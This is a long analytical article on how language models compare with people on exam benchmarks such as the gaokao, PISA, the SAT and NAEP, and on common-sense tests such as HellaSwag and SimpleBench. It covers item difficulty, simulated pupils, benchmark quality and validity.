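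The comparison has weaknesses. Many PISA mathematics questions depend on diagrams, which the public version of GPT-4 couldn't process in March 2023. Prompting may matter too, since GPT-4 did far worse on the SAT questions when it answered without reasoning first. Either problem could explain the low PISA score as much as an inability to do simple mathematics.

A later study, *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025), gave models 122 questions from PISA tests of 2012 and earlier, along with the image each one needs. One question is how some dice would look from above. GPT-4o scored 71.0% on the English versions, and the best openly available model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 69.4%. Questions about space and geometry were especially hard, with error rates of 50 to 79% across the six languages tested.

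We can't compare that 71% directly with the 51% for students in the OECD's study. Haller and colleagues used different questions, kept only those with pictures, and had GPT-4o reword some of them and write missing answer options. They also tried to place the models on PISA's official scale, using the few questions whose difficulty values they could obtain. On that scale the models did worse than the students in mathematics, though Haller and colleagues advise caution because those questions are only part of their set.

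All of these models are now old. The OECD has since moved to a broader set of indicators that rate AI against human abilities. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that the first version of the indicators did not reflect 2025 systems and that an update is planned for early 2026. These ratings may be useful for policy, but they don't replace a test in which a current model and a sample of people answer the same questions.

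### An ordinary adult with a gaokao paper

Under GAOKAO-Bench's scheme for the science stream, objective questions carry 331 of the gaokao's 750 marks, so someone who guessed at all of them would get roughly a quarter of those marks, or 83. An ordinary adult would surely beat that, mostly in Chinese, where long experience of reading and writing helps. In mathematics, physics and chemistry, many adults would probably do little better than chance on questions that need a formula, because they never learned it or haven't used it for years.

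Adults would therefore differ from candidates in which questions they answer correctly, as well as in their total scores. A well-read fifty-year-old might outscore most school-leavers on a reading passage but be unable to start a question about complex numbers. The Rasch model assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone, and this could fail between candidates and older adults, even without including language models.

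Turning this into an estimated total would be rash because PIAAC did not include China, the American quiz covers much simpler science, and the Chinese survey mixes knowledge with reasoning. AGIEval's human averages don't help either, since most come from exam candidates or a few students.

Some comparisons between models and ordinary adults are possible without adults' exam scores. A model that beats the median candidate in gaokao physics almost certainly beats the typical adult on the same questions, because the candidates have just spent years preparing for them. This reasoning is weaker for Chinese, where some adults may be better than the candidates, and it doesn't apply to knowledge that the exam leaves out.

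Researchers could measure how well Chinese adults answer gaokao questions without asking anyone to sit a whole exam. In PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, everyone answers the same 16 easy questions, and the OECD draws the rest of each person's test from a larger pool. A survey of randomly chosen Chinese adults could divide up gaokao questions in the same way, giving each person only two or three.

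## Whether questions that are hard for people are hard for models

If researchers measured how hard each gaokao question is for Chinese adults, a developer could use the results to guess where a model will go wrong, but only if models tend to fail where people do. Predicting where people will fail is a separate ability. A mathematics teacher and an equally good mathematician who has never taught might both get full marks on a school paper, but perhaps only the teacher would know which problem most of the class will get wrong.

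### The GAOKAO-Eval study

Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-Eval*, argued that a high gaokao score doesn't show that a model has abilities like a person's. To rule out leakage, they tested models released before 6 June 2024 on that month's gaokao. The models included GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and the team's own WQX, trained on 17.5 million exam questions. Fifty-four experienced gaokao examiners marked the written answers, including essays and worked solutions, without knowing that they came from AI. Each answer's final mark was the average of marks from at least three examiners.

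The team rated the difficulty of every question and compared the ratings with the models' scoring rates. People's scores should fall as questions get harder, but the models' scores hardly fell. Models earned similar scores on the first and last questions of an exam paper, although the last was harder. The ratings correlated only weakly with the scores, which varied widely among questions with similar ratings.

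Lei and colleagues also fitted the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. They measured the fit with R², which compares the curve's errors with the errors from predicting the same average score for every question:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the curve) / (squared errors when predicting the average)

R² is 1 for a curve that fits perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than the average. This curve had an R² of about −0.22, so its squared errors were about 22% larger than those from predicting the average regardless of difficulty.

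R² can be low even when difficulty affects answers just as the ratings predict, because individual right and wrong answers are so noisy. Suppose a pupil has a 70% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance on each hard one, and the exam has equal numbers of both. Predictions using these exact chances would have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while predicting 50% every time would give 0.25. R² would therefore be only 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16.

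A negative R² may mean that the models' scores had little to do with difficulty, or that the difficulty ratings were on the wrong scale. The Rasch formula fixes how steeply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises, so badly scaled ratings would produce a poor fit even if every model did worse on harder questions. Fitting the same curve to real candidates' scores would have helped to separate these explanations, but Lei and colleagues compared the models only with the theoretical curve.

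### Where the difficulty ratings came from

The main objection to GAOKAO-Eval is that it never measured how hard the questions were for candidates. Lei and colleagues estimated difficulty by combining human annotators' ratings with Elo, a method for ranking chess players by their game results. They used Elo to rank questions compared in pairs, with language models making some of the comparisons. The resulting ratings had a correlation of up to 0.94 with those of human experts. But experts can misjudge what candidates will find hard, and errors in the ratings would weaken their correlation with anyone's scores, whether human or model.

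Lei and colleagues also point to the care taken in setting the gaokao. They say the setters try out questions on recruited students, which ensures that scores follow a bell curve. That passage cites only a 2022 paper about recommending university courses, *New Ontology and Knowledge Graph for University Curriculum Recommendation*. The claim about the trials may be true, but it needs a better source. GAOKAO-Eval doesn't use results from any such trials.

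The evidence that teachers disagreed about the models' answers is weaker still. The team counted the share of marks more than one standard deviation from the mean and found that it exceeded 32%, which they considered too high. On any bell curve, about 32% of values are that far from the mean, however closely the markers agree. The measure can also miss real disagreement. If half the teachers gave an answer 0 marks and the other half gave it 10, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 5, so no mark would be more than one standard deviation from the mean and the measure would be zero.

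The share reached 41% in politics and was often below 20% in physics. The team didn't calculate it for human candidates' answers, so we can't tell whether AI answers were unusually hard to mark. The team's examples of odd answers are more persuasive. One model invented a classical Chinese poem, and another copied out a whole passage instead of summarising it.

Lei and colleagues also replaced their difficulty ratings with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI's o1 model produced for each question, and R² rose from −0.22 to 0.10. They suggest that models have their own order of difficulty, which reasoning length partly captures. But reasoning length may also reflect what people find hard. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that features of a model's solution, such as the number of steps, predict how hard new mathematics questions are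 for people. The fit may therefore have improved only because the original ratings were poor.

### Questions that real examinees had answered

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions whose difficulty came from tests on real students. They included 667 from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), 793 from Cambridge tests of English reading, and 2,723 from the SAT, labelled easy, medium or hard. More than 300 medical students had tried each USMLE question.

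To see whether models fail where people do, the team gave the questions to 21 models, from the small Llama2-7B to GPT-5. They treated each language model as a student and fitted a Rasch model to the right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question was for models. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare these difficulties with those for people. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

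| Exam | Correlation between difficulty for models and for people | Hardest third for people: solved by over 90% of models | Other two-thirds: solved by over 90% of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 70% | 78% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 22% | 42% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 56% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 66% |

In SAT mathematics, nearly all the models solved about a third of the questions that people found hardest and about two-thirds of the rest. So questions that were hard for people were usually harder for models too, with many exceptions. On the medical exam, the gap was only eight points. A likely reason is that medical students struggle to remember uncommon facts, while a model trained on a great deal of medical text may recall a rare disease almost as easily as a common one.

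Using more models doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that used 65 models as examinees and found a correlation of 0.35 between difficulty for the models and difficulty for people. That may still help an examiner who has no other information. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) concludes from such work that models' answers contain useful signals about difficulty.

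Researchers need people's answers to tell whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. *K-12EduBench* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues) estimated each question's difficulty from models' answers alone. These estimates help to compare models but can't show whether pupils would struggle with the same questions.

### Too few errors to rank the questions

The correlations are low partly because the models made few mistakes. On 76% of the medical questions, at most two of the 21 models failed.

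With so few failures, the order of the questions by failure rate is largely a matter of chance. If each model has a 2% chance of failing one question and a 4% chance of failing another, we would expect only 0.4 failures on the first and 0.8 on the second among 21 models. Often, no model would fail either one. A researcher would need about 580 models with independent errors for the gap between the two failure rates to be twice its standard error. Models trained on much the same text are unlikely to make independent errors.

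A single strong model's results reveal even less about which questions are hard. A model that scores 148 out of 150 in gaokao mathematics may have lost both marks on one question, in which case its result doesn't show which of the others was hardest. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* notes that this problem is worst for easy questions, because nearly all the simulated examinees answer them correctly. Researchers ranking questions by difficulty may therefore learn more from older, weaker models than from the best current ones.

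But a shortage of errors probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. If the 76% of medical questions that nearly all the models solved were tied, and the models ranked the rest exactly as the students did, Spearman's correlation would be √(1 − 0.756³), or about 0.75, far above the actual 0.13. Random variation in the small numbers of failures would lower it further, but probably not to 0.13. The Cambridge questions had the smallest share that nearly all the models solved, 36%, but their correlation was lower than that of SAT mathematics, where the share was 55%.

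### Can models predict what people will find hard?

A model that makes few mistakes could still be good at predicting which questions people get wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this by showing each model a question with its correct answer and asking it to rate the question's difficulty. Across models and exams, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with difficulty for people. The correlation was highest for SAT mathematics (0.41) and lowest for the medical exam (0.13).

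Models that answered more questions correctly weren't reliably better at judging the questions' difficulty for people. GPT-4.1's ratings had the highest average correlation with people's results, 0.44. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, but its correlation was 0.34. The models' ratings also agreed more closely with one another than with people's results, so averaging ratings from many models would not necessarily remove the error.

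The four correlations between difficulty derived from models' own mistakes and difficulty for people average 0.28, the same as the average for the models' ratings. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty derived from mistakes matches "even worse" than the ratings do, but this is true only in comparison with the better raters, such as GPT-4.1.

They also conclude that models can't predict their own failures. When a model answered one question correctly and another incorrectly, it had rated the one it missed as harder only 56% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. But the team asked the models to rate difficulty as a teacher or test developer would. A model could rate a question as easy for students and still report low confidence in its own answer if asked, so this result is weak evidence about introspection.

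The ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, provides another set of questions with official difficulties. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate 1,031 of its multiple-choice questions from 1 to 10. The official figures come from a formula that extends the Rasch model:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

As before, θ is a candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The parameter a describes how sharply the question separates weaker candidates from stronger ones, and c allows for guessing. If c is 0.2, a candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly (0.2 + 0.8/2), compared with 50% in the Rasch model.

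With each model's best prompt, the highest correlation between ratings and official difficulty was 0.37, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models usually rated questions as too easy. Their smallest typical error was 1.40 points, compared with 1.19 for giving every question the average rating. A low typical error can be misleading, though, because giving every question the average rating doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Adding a fixed amount to all of a model's ratings would correct much of the underestimation but wouldn't change how the questions are ranked.

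Brant and colleagues gave the models a slightly different exam from the students', translating the questions into English and replacing the pictures in 38% of them with written descriptions. In mathematics, the students found questions with pictures easier than the others, while the models rated the two kinds as about equally hard. The pictures may have helped the students in ways that a written description couldn't.

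Newer models have not clearly improved at judging how hard a question is. Wang and colleagues used 1,443 reading and writing questions from an American admissions test and reserved 217 for testing. Of the 65 hard questions in that test set, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 28 as hard at its best setting, while the much newer GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 3. GPT-5.4 labelled 81 of the 217 questions correctly, barely more than the 77 it would have got by calling every question easy.

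Part of the problem is where a model draws the line between easy and hard. GPT-5.4's labels still had a correlation of 0.40 with the true levels, so they contained some information about the order of difficulty. Telling GPT-5 to take the role of a weak student raised its agreement with the true levels from 0.14 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the team trained on questions with known difficulties, did best with 0.63. Models asked for a rating without such training evidently miss some of the clues in a question's text.

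### Simulated pupils

In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play the part of pupils instead of judging the questions. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a nationally representative sample of American pupils. NAEP's difficulty figures therefore describe a whole school population much better than those of a university entrance exam.

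When the team directly asked ten models what percentage of pupils would answer each question correctly, the correlations between their estimates and the real percentages were close to zero. GPT-4o did little better, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.15. In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.55 on SAT mathematics. The two studies used different prompts and different questions, and questions for a single school grade may vary less in difficulty, so we should be cautious about generalising from either result.

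For the simulation, the team prompted a model to answer each question as 300 different pupils. Of these, 75 were below the basic level, 105 basic, 75 proficient and 45 advanced, and the prompts described what pupils at each level can do. The share of simulated pupils who answered correctly predicted the real percentages much better.

| Method | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model (Gemma-2-9b) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
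| Average of all ten models | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Three of the best models combined | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The bottom row probably overstates how well the method would work on new questions, because the team picked those three models for their good results. The middle row is a safer guide.

The NAEP questions and results are public, so the models may have seen them in training. But if they had memorised the published percentages, they should have reproduced them when asked directly.

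Acquaye and colleagues found that models weaker at mathematics tended to simulate pupils better. Gemma-2-9b, which answered 72% of the questions correctly when it wasn't playing a role, did better than Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 93% correctly. This may be because strong models have trouble making a pupil's mistakes. But mathematical ability can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8b and Gemma-3-27b answered 81% and 83% correctly, yet Llama's correlations were around 0.43 and Gemma's were at least 0.70.

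Li, Chen and colleagues had much less success with role-play. Telling a model to answer as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. They deliberately described little of what a weak student can do, while Acquaye and colleagues used the NAEP's definitions of each level. The prompts may therefore explain much of the difference in results.

Even good simulated pupils didn't make the same mistakes as real ones. The simulated pupils' most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31 to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Chance is 33% for questions with four options, since three of them are wrong, not 25% as Acquaye and colleagues state, so the worst models did no better than guessing. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which models' errors had a different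 pattern from people's.

This limits what a developer can do with the method. Simulated pupils may help find questions that are too hard for a class, but a tutor needs to know which misunderstanding led a child to the wrong answer.

### Mistakes on easy questions

People who rely on a model may care more about whether they can trust it with simple tasks than about whether it finds the same questions hard as they do. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that questions that were easy for people were generally easy for several families of models too. But no range of questions was so easy that users could count on the larger, more heavily tuned models to make no mistakes. A model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then get 3,913 + 92 wrong.

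Such a mistake is dangerous because people don't expect it. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València news release about the study, describes a mismatch between where people expect models to fail and where they do fail. Someone who has watched a model solve a hard problem may not check its answer to an easy one.

The study covered models that are now old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. These examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that the problem persisted in those models, but not how common it was.

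Li, Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of how often models fail questions that people find easy. They took the third of questions that people found easiest and counted those that more than half of the models failed. There were none in the medical exam or in SAT reading and writing, 0.4% in the Cambridge tests and 1.3% (about six questions) in SAT mathematics. Almost none of the easy questions were therefore hard for most models, but an individual model could still have made occasional mistakes that this count left out.

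Current models make fewer mistakes, but an exam is too short to show that they make none. Claude Opus 5.5 got a perfect score on 74 questions from South Korea's entrance exam, yet at 95% confidence its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 4%. To show that a model fails fewer than one easy question in 1,000, testers would need it to answer about 3,000 easy questions without a mistake.

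### Whether an exam that is valid for people is valid for a model

Even if people and models find the same exam questions hard, their scores may support different conclusions about them. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, give the example of the bar exam. We can reasonably predict that a student who does well will make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed for the exam is also useful at work. A model that does well can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but it may still be unable to advise a nervous client or use good judgment when the facts are unclear.

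Sühr and colleagues object to using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI for two reasons. First, examiners choose and calibrate questions for a particular population. The SAT is meant for teenagers, so nobody would use it to assess young children, and a language model differs from teenagers even more than young children do. Second, the trait itself may not exist in a model in the same form, in which case recalibrating the test wouldn't help.

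They also warn that similar average scores are poor evidence of a shared trait. In a personality test with answers from 1 to 5, some questions are scored in reverse, so choosing the same option every time can give an average near 3, which is also where people's averages often fall. An exam with an answer key is harder to pass by accident, but two examinees can still get the same total by answering different questions correctly.

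A model can also find the right answer through a shortcut that the examiner didn't intend. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on psychological testing of language models, cites work in which leading models such as o3 reached human-level accuracy but often relied on such shortcuts. Pupils use shortcuts too, such as ruling out options one by one. Examiners know the common ones and can write questions to defeat them, but they have less experience with the shortcuts that models use.

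The studies of item difficulty partly test these arguments. If an exam measured a single ability in both people and models, as the Rasch model assumes, questions would have the same order of difficulty for both groups, apart from chance. The two orders are somewhat more alike on SAT mathematics than on the USMLE, the medical exam. A model and a medical student with equal USMLE scores probably failed different questions, so the student's score is a poor guide to what the model doesn't know.

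One reply is that researchers can check what an exam score means for models without assuming that models resemble people. They could give several models both a law exam and realistic legal tasks, then see whether the models with higher exam scores did better on the tasks. Bean and colleagues call this kind of link with future performance predictive validity. If the link were strong, a law firm could use the exam to choose between models, even if the models reached their answers differently from lawyers.

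*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes another approach, which uses correlations between benchmarks. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different abilities should correlate less (discriminant validity).

Zan and colleagues found that AGIEval and the school science benchmark ARC rank small models in much the same order. This is a mixed result for exam benchmarks on these criteria. It supports the view that both benchmarks reflect some general capability, but it is also a reason to doubt that a high AGIEval score reveals much about a model's ability in law in particular.

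Models have done very well on gaokao papers that examiners wrote after the models' training, which shows that their ability extends to questions they had not seen. Riemer and Peter therefore go too far when they argue that developers who optimise AI for a test only make it better at that test. But the new papers have the same format as earlier ones, so these results don't show that the ability extends to a lawyer's or an engineer's daily work.

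Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, though they accept that comparing people and models on human tests can be informative. New tests could avoid some of the problems of using exams written for people, but their designers would still have to show what the scores predict. The case for new tests is also weaker when answering exam questions is the task someone wants a model to do. A pupil who wants help with gaokao physics needs a model that can solve gaokao physics problems and explain the solutions, whether or not the same problems are hard for it and for people.

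## How exam benchmarks compare with common-sense benchmarks

A model can solve gaokao physics problems and still overlook that ice melts in a hot frying pan. Researchers look for such gaps with common-sense benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning that most people have without special study. In 2024, models with good exam scores did very badly on some of these tests. By late 2026, the best models had roughly caught up with people on the best-known trick-question test in English. How much this means depends on how researchers chose the questions and which people they asked to answer them.

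### How researchers make common-sense questions

Several of the best-known common-sense benchmarks date from 2019 and 2020, and crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) wrote many of the questions. For CommonsenseQA, workers received a few related words from a network of everyday concepts and wrote questions that only one of them would answer. One question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain, and the answer is waterfall.

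WinoGrande tests whether a reader can tell what a word refers to. It grew out of the Winograd Schema Challenge. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) takes an example from that challenge in which a delivery truck zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast. People see at once that "it" is the truck, but if "fast" becomes "slow", "it" must be the bus. Crowd workers wrote tens of thousands of similar sentences for WinoGrande, and a program removed many that a model could answer from word associations alone.

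PIQA tests common sense about the physical world. Each item gives a goal and two proposed methods, only one of which works. In one item, the goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release the squeeze so that the bottle sucks up the yolk, while the wrong answer is to keep pushing instead of releasing.

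In HellaSwag, the reader picks the most likely continuation of a short text. *HellaSwag* (2019) gives the example of a woman chasing a dog outside to give it a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In a question about driving, one wrong option is to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. The right endings come from video captions and how-to articles, and the original GPT, an early language model, wrote the wrong ones. A program kept the wrong endings that models were most likely to mistake for right ones, and people then checked the results.

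Tests in other languages are mostly translations. XCOPA translates an English test about causes and effects. In one item from the English original, a man breaks his toe, and the reader must decide whether the cause was a hole in his sock or a hammer he dropped on his foot. XStoryCloze translates short stories with two possible endings. In one story from the English original, Karen goes to a concert with her new college roommate and finds it exhilarating, and the reader must decide whether the two become good friends or Karen hates her roommate.

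Unlike a broken toe, which means much the same everywhere, sharing a room in the first year of college means different things in different places. Even simple physical questions can be hard to translate. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers produced everyday questions in 141 language varieties. They translated 103 questions from English and found that at least 25 languages use a single verb for both "melt" and "dissolve", which spoiled a question about sugar. Ekpeye, spoken in Nigeria, has no words for north, south, east or west.

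The other part of *Global PIQA* avoids this problem because native speakers wrote its questions directly in their own languages, including Mandarin. The organisers asked for questions that an average native speaker could probably answer, and about 60% of the final set refers to things such as local foods and customs. One team read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. Reading questions to relatives is a better way to check whether knowledge is ordinary than having other AI researchers review them.

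Zhan, Wang and colleagues complain in *SCoRE* that most human-written common-sense questions need only a remembered fact or one step of reasoning. Their test, developed at Peking University and Huawei, has 100,000 questions in Chinese and English, which a program generates from a hand-built store of facts and rules. The questions need one to 30 steps, about seven on average.

One puzzle describes four zoo enclosures that hold a carp, a duck, a turkey and a fox, and asks which animal is in enclosure 1. The animal in enclosure 3 has four fewer legs than the one in enclosure 4, and the animal in enclosure 2 can swim. The difference in legs means the carp is in 3 and the fox is in 4. The duck goes in 2 because it swims, which leaves the turkey in 1. Wild turkeys can swim too, so the puzzle has a single answer only for people who don't know this.

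SimpleBench consists of trick questions and problems about space, time and people. In one of its public examples, Beth puts four whole ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. The task is to work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The right answer is 0, because the ice melts in the hot pan. The options also include 11, the number of cubes she added in the third minute if the total was 20 (five a minute for four minutes).

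| Benchmark | Source of questions | Who supplied the human score | Human score (%) | What makes an item hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | Exams and earlier datasets | Mostly exam candidates, with some small groups | 67 | Material that candidates study, problems with several steps |
| FoundaBench, common-sense part | Websites, web users, GPT-4 | Testers of unstated number and background | 68 | Cultural knowledge, aptitude-test puzzles |
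| CommonsenseQA | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | 89 | Wrong options closely related to the right one |
| HellaSwag | Captions and how-to articles, with wrong endings by a model | Crowd workers | About 95 | Wrong endings that fooled earlier models |
| WinoGrande | Crowd workers, then a filter | Crowd workers | 94 | Few clues from word associations |
| PIQA | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | 95 | Unusual uses of ordinary objects |
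| SCoRE | A program with hand-built rules | Human testers | 82 | Long chains of simple steps |
| SimpleBench | Its own team | Nine people | 84 | Misleading details |

People score much higher on most of the common-sense tests than on AGIEval, even though exam candidates prepare and the crowd workers who take the common-sense tests don't. Because the groups differ, the gap is only a rough guide to how much harder exam questions are.

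### Nine people and millions of candidates

The human score on SimpleBench has been very influential for a figure based on nine people. Philip wrote in *Simple Bench*, an early version of the site, that English speakers, including clever high-school pupils, could score over 90%. When the team tested the nine people, they averaged 83.7%. Tabbit, a browser company, reports in *SimpleBench* (2026) that each of them answered 25 randomly chosen questions. All were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics.

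That makes 225 answers to a test of just over 200 questions, or about one person per question. The standard error of the average is about 2.5 points, so even if the nine were typical of such people, the true figure could be from about 79% to 89%. The range would be wider if the nine differed much in ability. These results therefore can't show whether a model that scores 82% or 87% does better or worse than people.

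Exam averages have the opposite weakness. The median gaokao mark has almost no sampling error, but it reflects exam candidates rather than adults in general.

Some of SCoRE's human scores also look unreliable. People averaged 96% on the English questions about social relationships and 71% on the Chinese ones, although the same program produced both sets of questions. The best human scores in each category, such as 96.67% and 86.67%, are consistent with sets of 30 questions, in which a few confusing items could change the average a lot.

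### Faulty questions, and questions nobody needs to read

Common-sense questions don't go through the kind of checks that national exam questions do. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the 10,042 HellaSwag questions that researchers normally use for faults. They compared its judgments on a sample with those of two sets of human annotators, and in most cases it matched at least one set.

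It found grammatical mistakes or typing errors in 31% of the question texts and 24% of the correct answers. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong option was plainly absurd. One such option says that a car seat's colour will improve if you use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats.

Misspellings in HellaSwag are mostly a nuisance, but 8% of the questions had more than one good answer and about 1% had the wrong answer marked as best. A perfect reasoner that chose at random between two good answers on the 8% and lost the mark on the 1% would score about 95%, the same as people do. Above that level, a higher score may mean only that a model has learned the test-makers' habits.

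Chizhov and colleagues also removed the question text and left only the four endings. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. All ten models in one comparison got the same 18% of questions right without seeing the text. Models often kept the same wrong answers too, which memorising the answer key can't explain.

They conclude that for most questions the text plays no decisive role. This is too strong, because a model can give the same answer with and without the text even when the text would have been enough to settle it. Judging by their figures, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, shown all the options together, scored 92% with the text and 70% without it, a difference of 22 points. Still, a model that never sees the text ought to score 25%, the rate for guessing among four options.

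The team ran the same check on three other tests, using Google's Gemma 3 12B.

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | With the question (%) | Without the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| Global PIQA, English part | 50 | 84.6 | 79.7 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 |

WinoGrande does best because its options are only a word or two, which give no clue to the answer without the sentence. But Gemma scored little better than chance on WinoGrande even with the sentence, so removing the sentence could not lower its score much.

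The results for PIQA are less damaging than those for HellaSwag, because rejecting a wrong answer in PIQA without seeing the goal can still take the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test. For example, a reader needs that knowledge to tell that pushing a bottle against a yolk doesn't create suction. Rejecting HellaSwag's sentence about "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl or vinyl" takes only a sense of normal English.

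In a similar check, exam questions were harder to answer from the options alone. When researchers removed the questions from M3KE, the Chinese exam benchmark, six small models scored between 26% and 31%, close to guessing. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than all six, scored about 47% on HellaSwag without the question. A likely reason for the difference is that examiners write wrong answers that are false only in relation to the question.

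Other common-sense benchmarks share HellaSwag's weakness. Chizhov and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of more than 100 of them that found widespread quality problems. As early as 2018, *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* questioned whether high scores on such tests showed that a system had any common sense.

### How far people agree about common sense

Careful editing could remove the typing errors, but people may still disagree about the answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* uses 4,407 statements and 2,046 people's ratings from an earlier study by Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts. Each person rated 50 statements, so about 23 people judged each one. Among those who rated each statement, 89% agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, but only 57% (12 of 21) agreed that eighty per cent of success is showing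 up.

The study scores each person and model in two ways. Consensus is the share of statements on which their own view matches the majority's, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's view. The overall score, called commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

If someone shares the majority view on 80% of statements and correctly predicts it on 90%, their score is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. This geometric mean penalises people who are good at only one of the two. A model that rejects a popular saying but correctly predicts that most people believe it loses points for consensus and gains them for awareness, as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did with the saying about success.

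The 35 models averaged 72%, and 25 of them scored below the median person. The best, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and did better than 64.5% of people. GPT-4 scored 80.6%, barely more than the 80.4% scored by Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller and older kind of model. Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third of people.

These results are weak evidence of whether the models lack everyday facts. With only 21 raters, the share of people who agree with the statement about success and showing up could be anywhere from about 37% to 76%, so a second group might well have reversed the majority. A model loses credit for disagreeing with 12 of the 21 raters just as it does for denying something that everybody believes. The statements also include aphorisms and opinions, which have no clear right answer.

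The disagreement does matter for common-sense benchmarks with fixed answers. The study cites audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers in such tests. Exams have an advantage because a syllabus settles what counts as correct. An adult who disagrees with the official answer to a gaokao physics question is almost certainly wrong, whereas people may disagree about how long a first-year student would stay friends with her roommate because they know different students.

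### From 18% to 87% on SimpleBench

SimpleBench gives the clearest record of how the gap between models and people has changed. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, models answer 213 questions with six options each, and the published score is the average of five runs.

| Date | Best model | Score (%) | Difference from the nine people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 41.7 | −42.0 |
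| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 76.4 | −7.3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81.9 | −1.8 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 86.6 | +2.9 |

The first two rows come from SimpleBench's November 2025 leaderboard, the third from Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records, and the last from Tabbit. The title of SimpleBench's page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, was out of date by the autumn of 2026. By then, GPT-6 Astra Pro had also passed the human average with 86.5%, and GPT-6 Astra had matched that average with 83.6%.

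The standard prompt that Epoch AI reproduces gives the models a small hint by telling them to pick "the most realistic answer". This is useful for trick questions such as an arithmetic problem about ice in a frying pan. The hint can't explain the improvement since 2024, because the older models got it too.

OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison between exams and common-sense tests.

| Model | Exam result | Common-sense result |
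|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% of the marks on three gaokao papers, 2024 | 17.8% on SimpleBench, 44.8% on SCoRE |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% in natural sciences, University of Tokyo, 2026 | 45.8% on SimpleBench |
| Newest models of autumn 2026 | Full marks on South Korea's entrance exam | 83.6% and 86.5% on SimpleBench |

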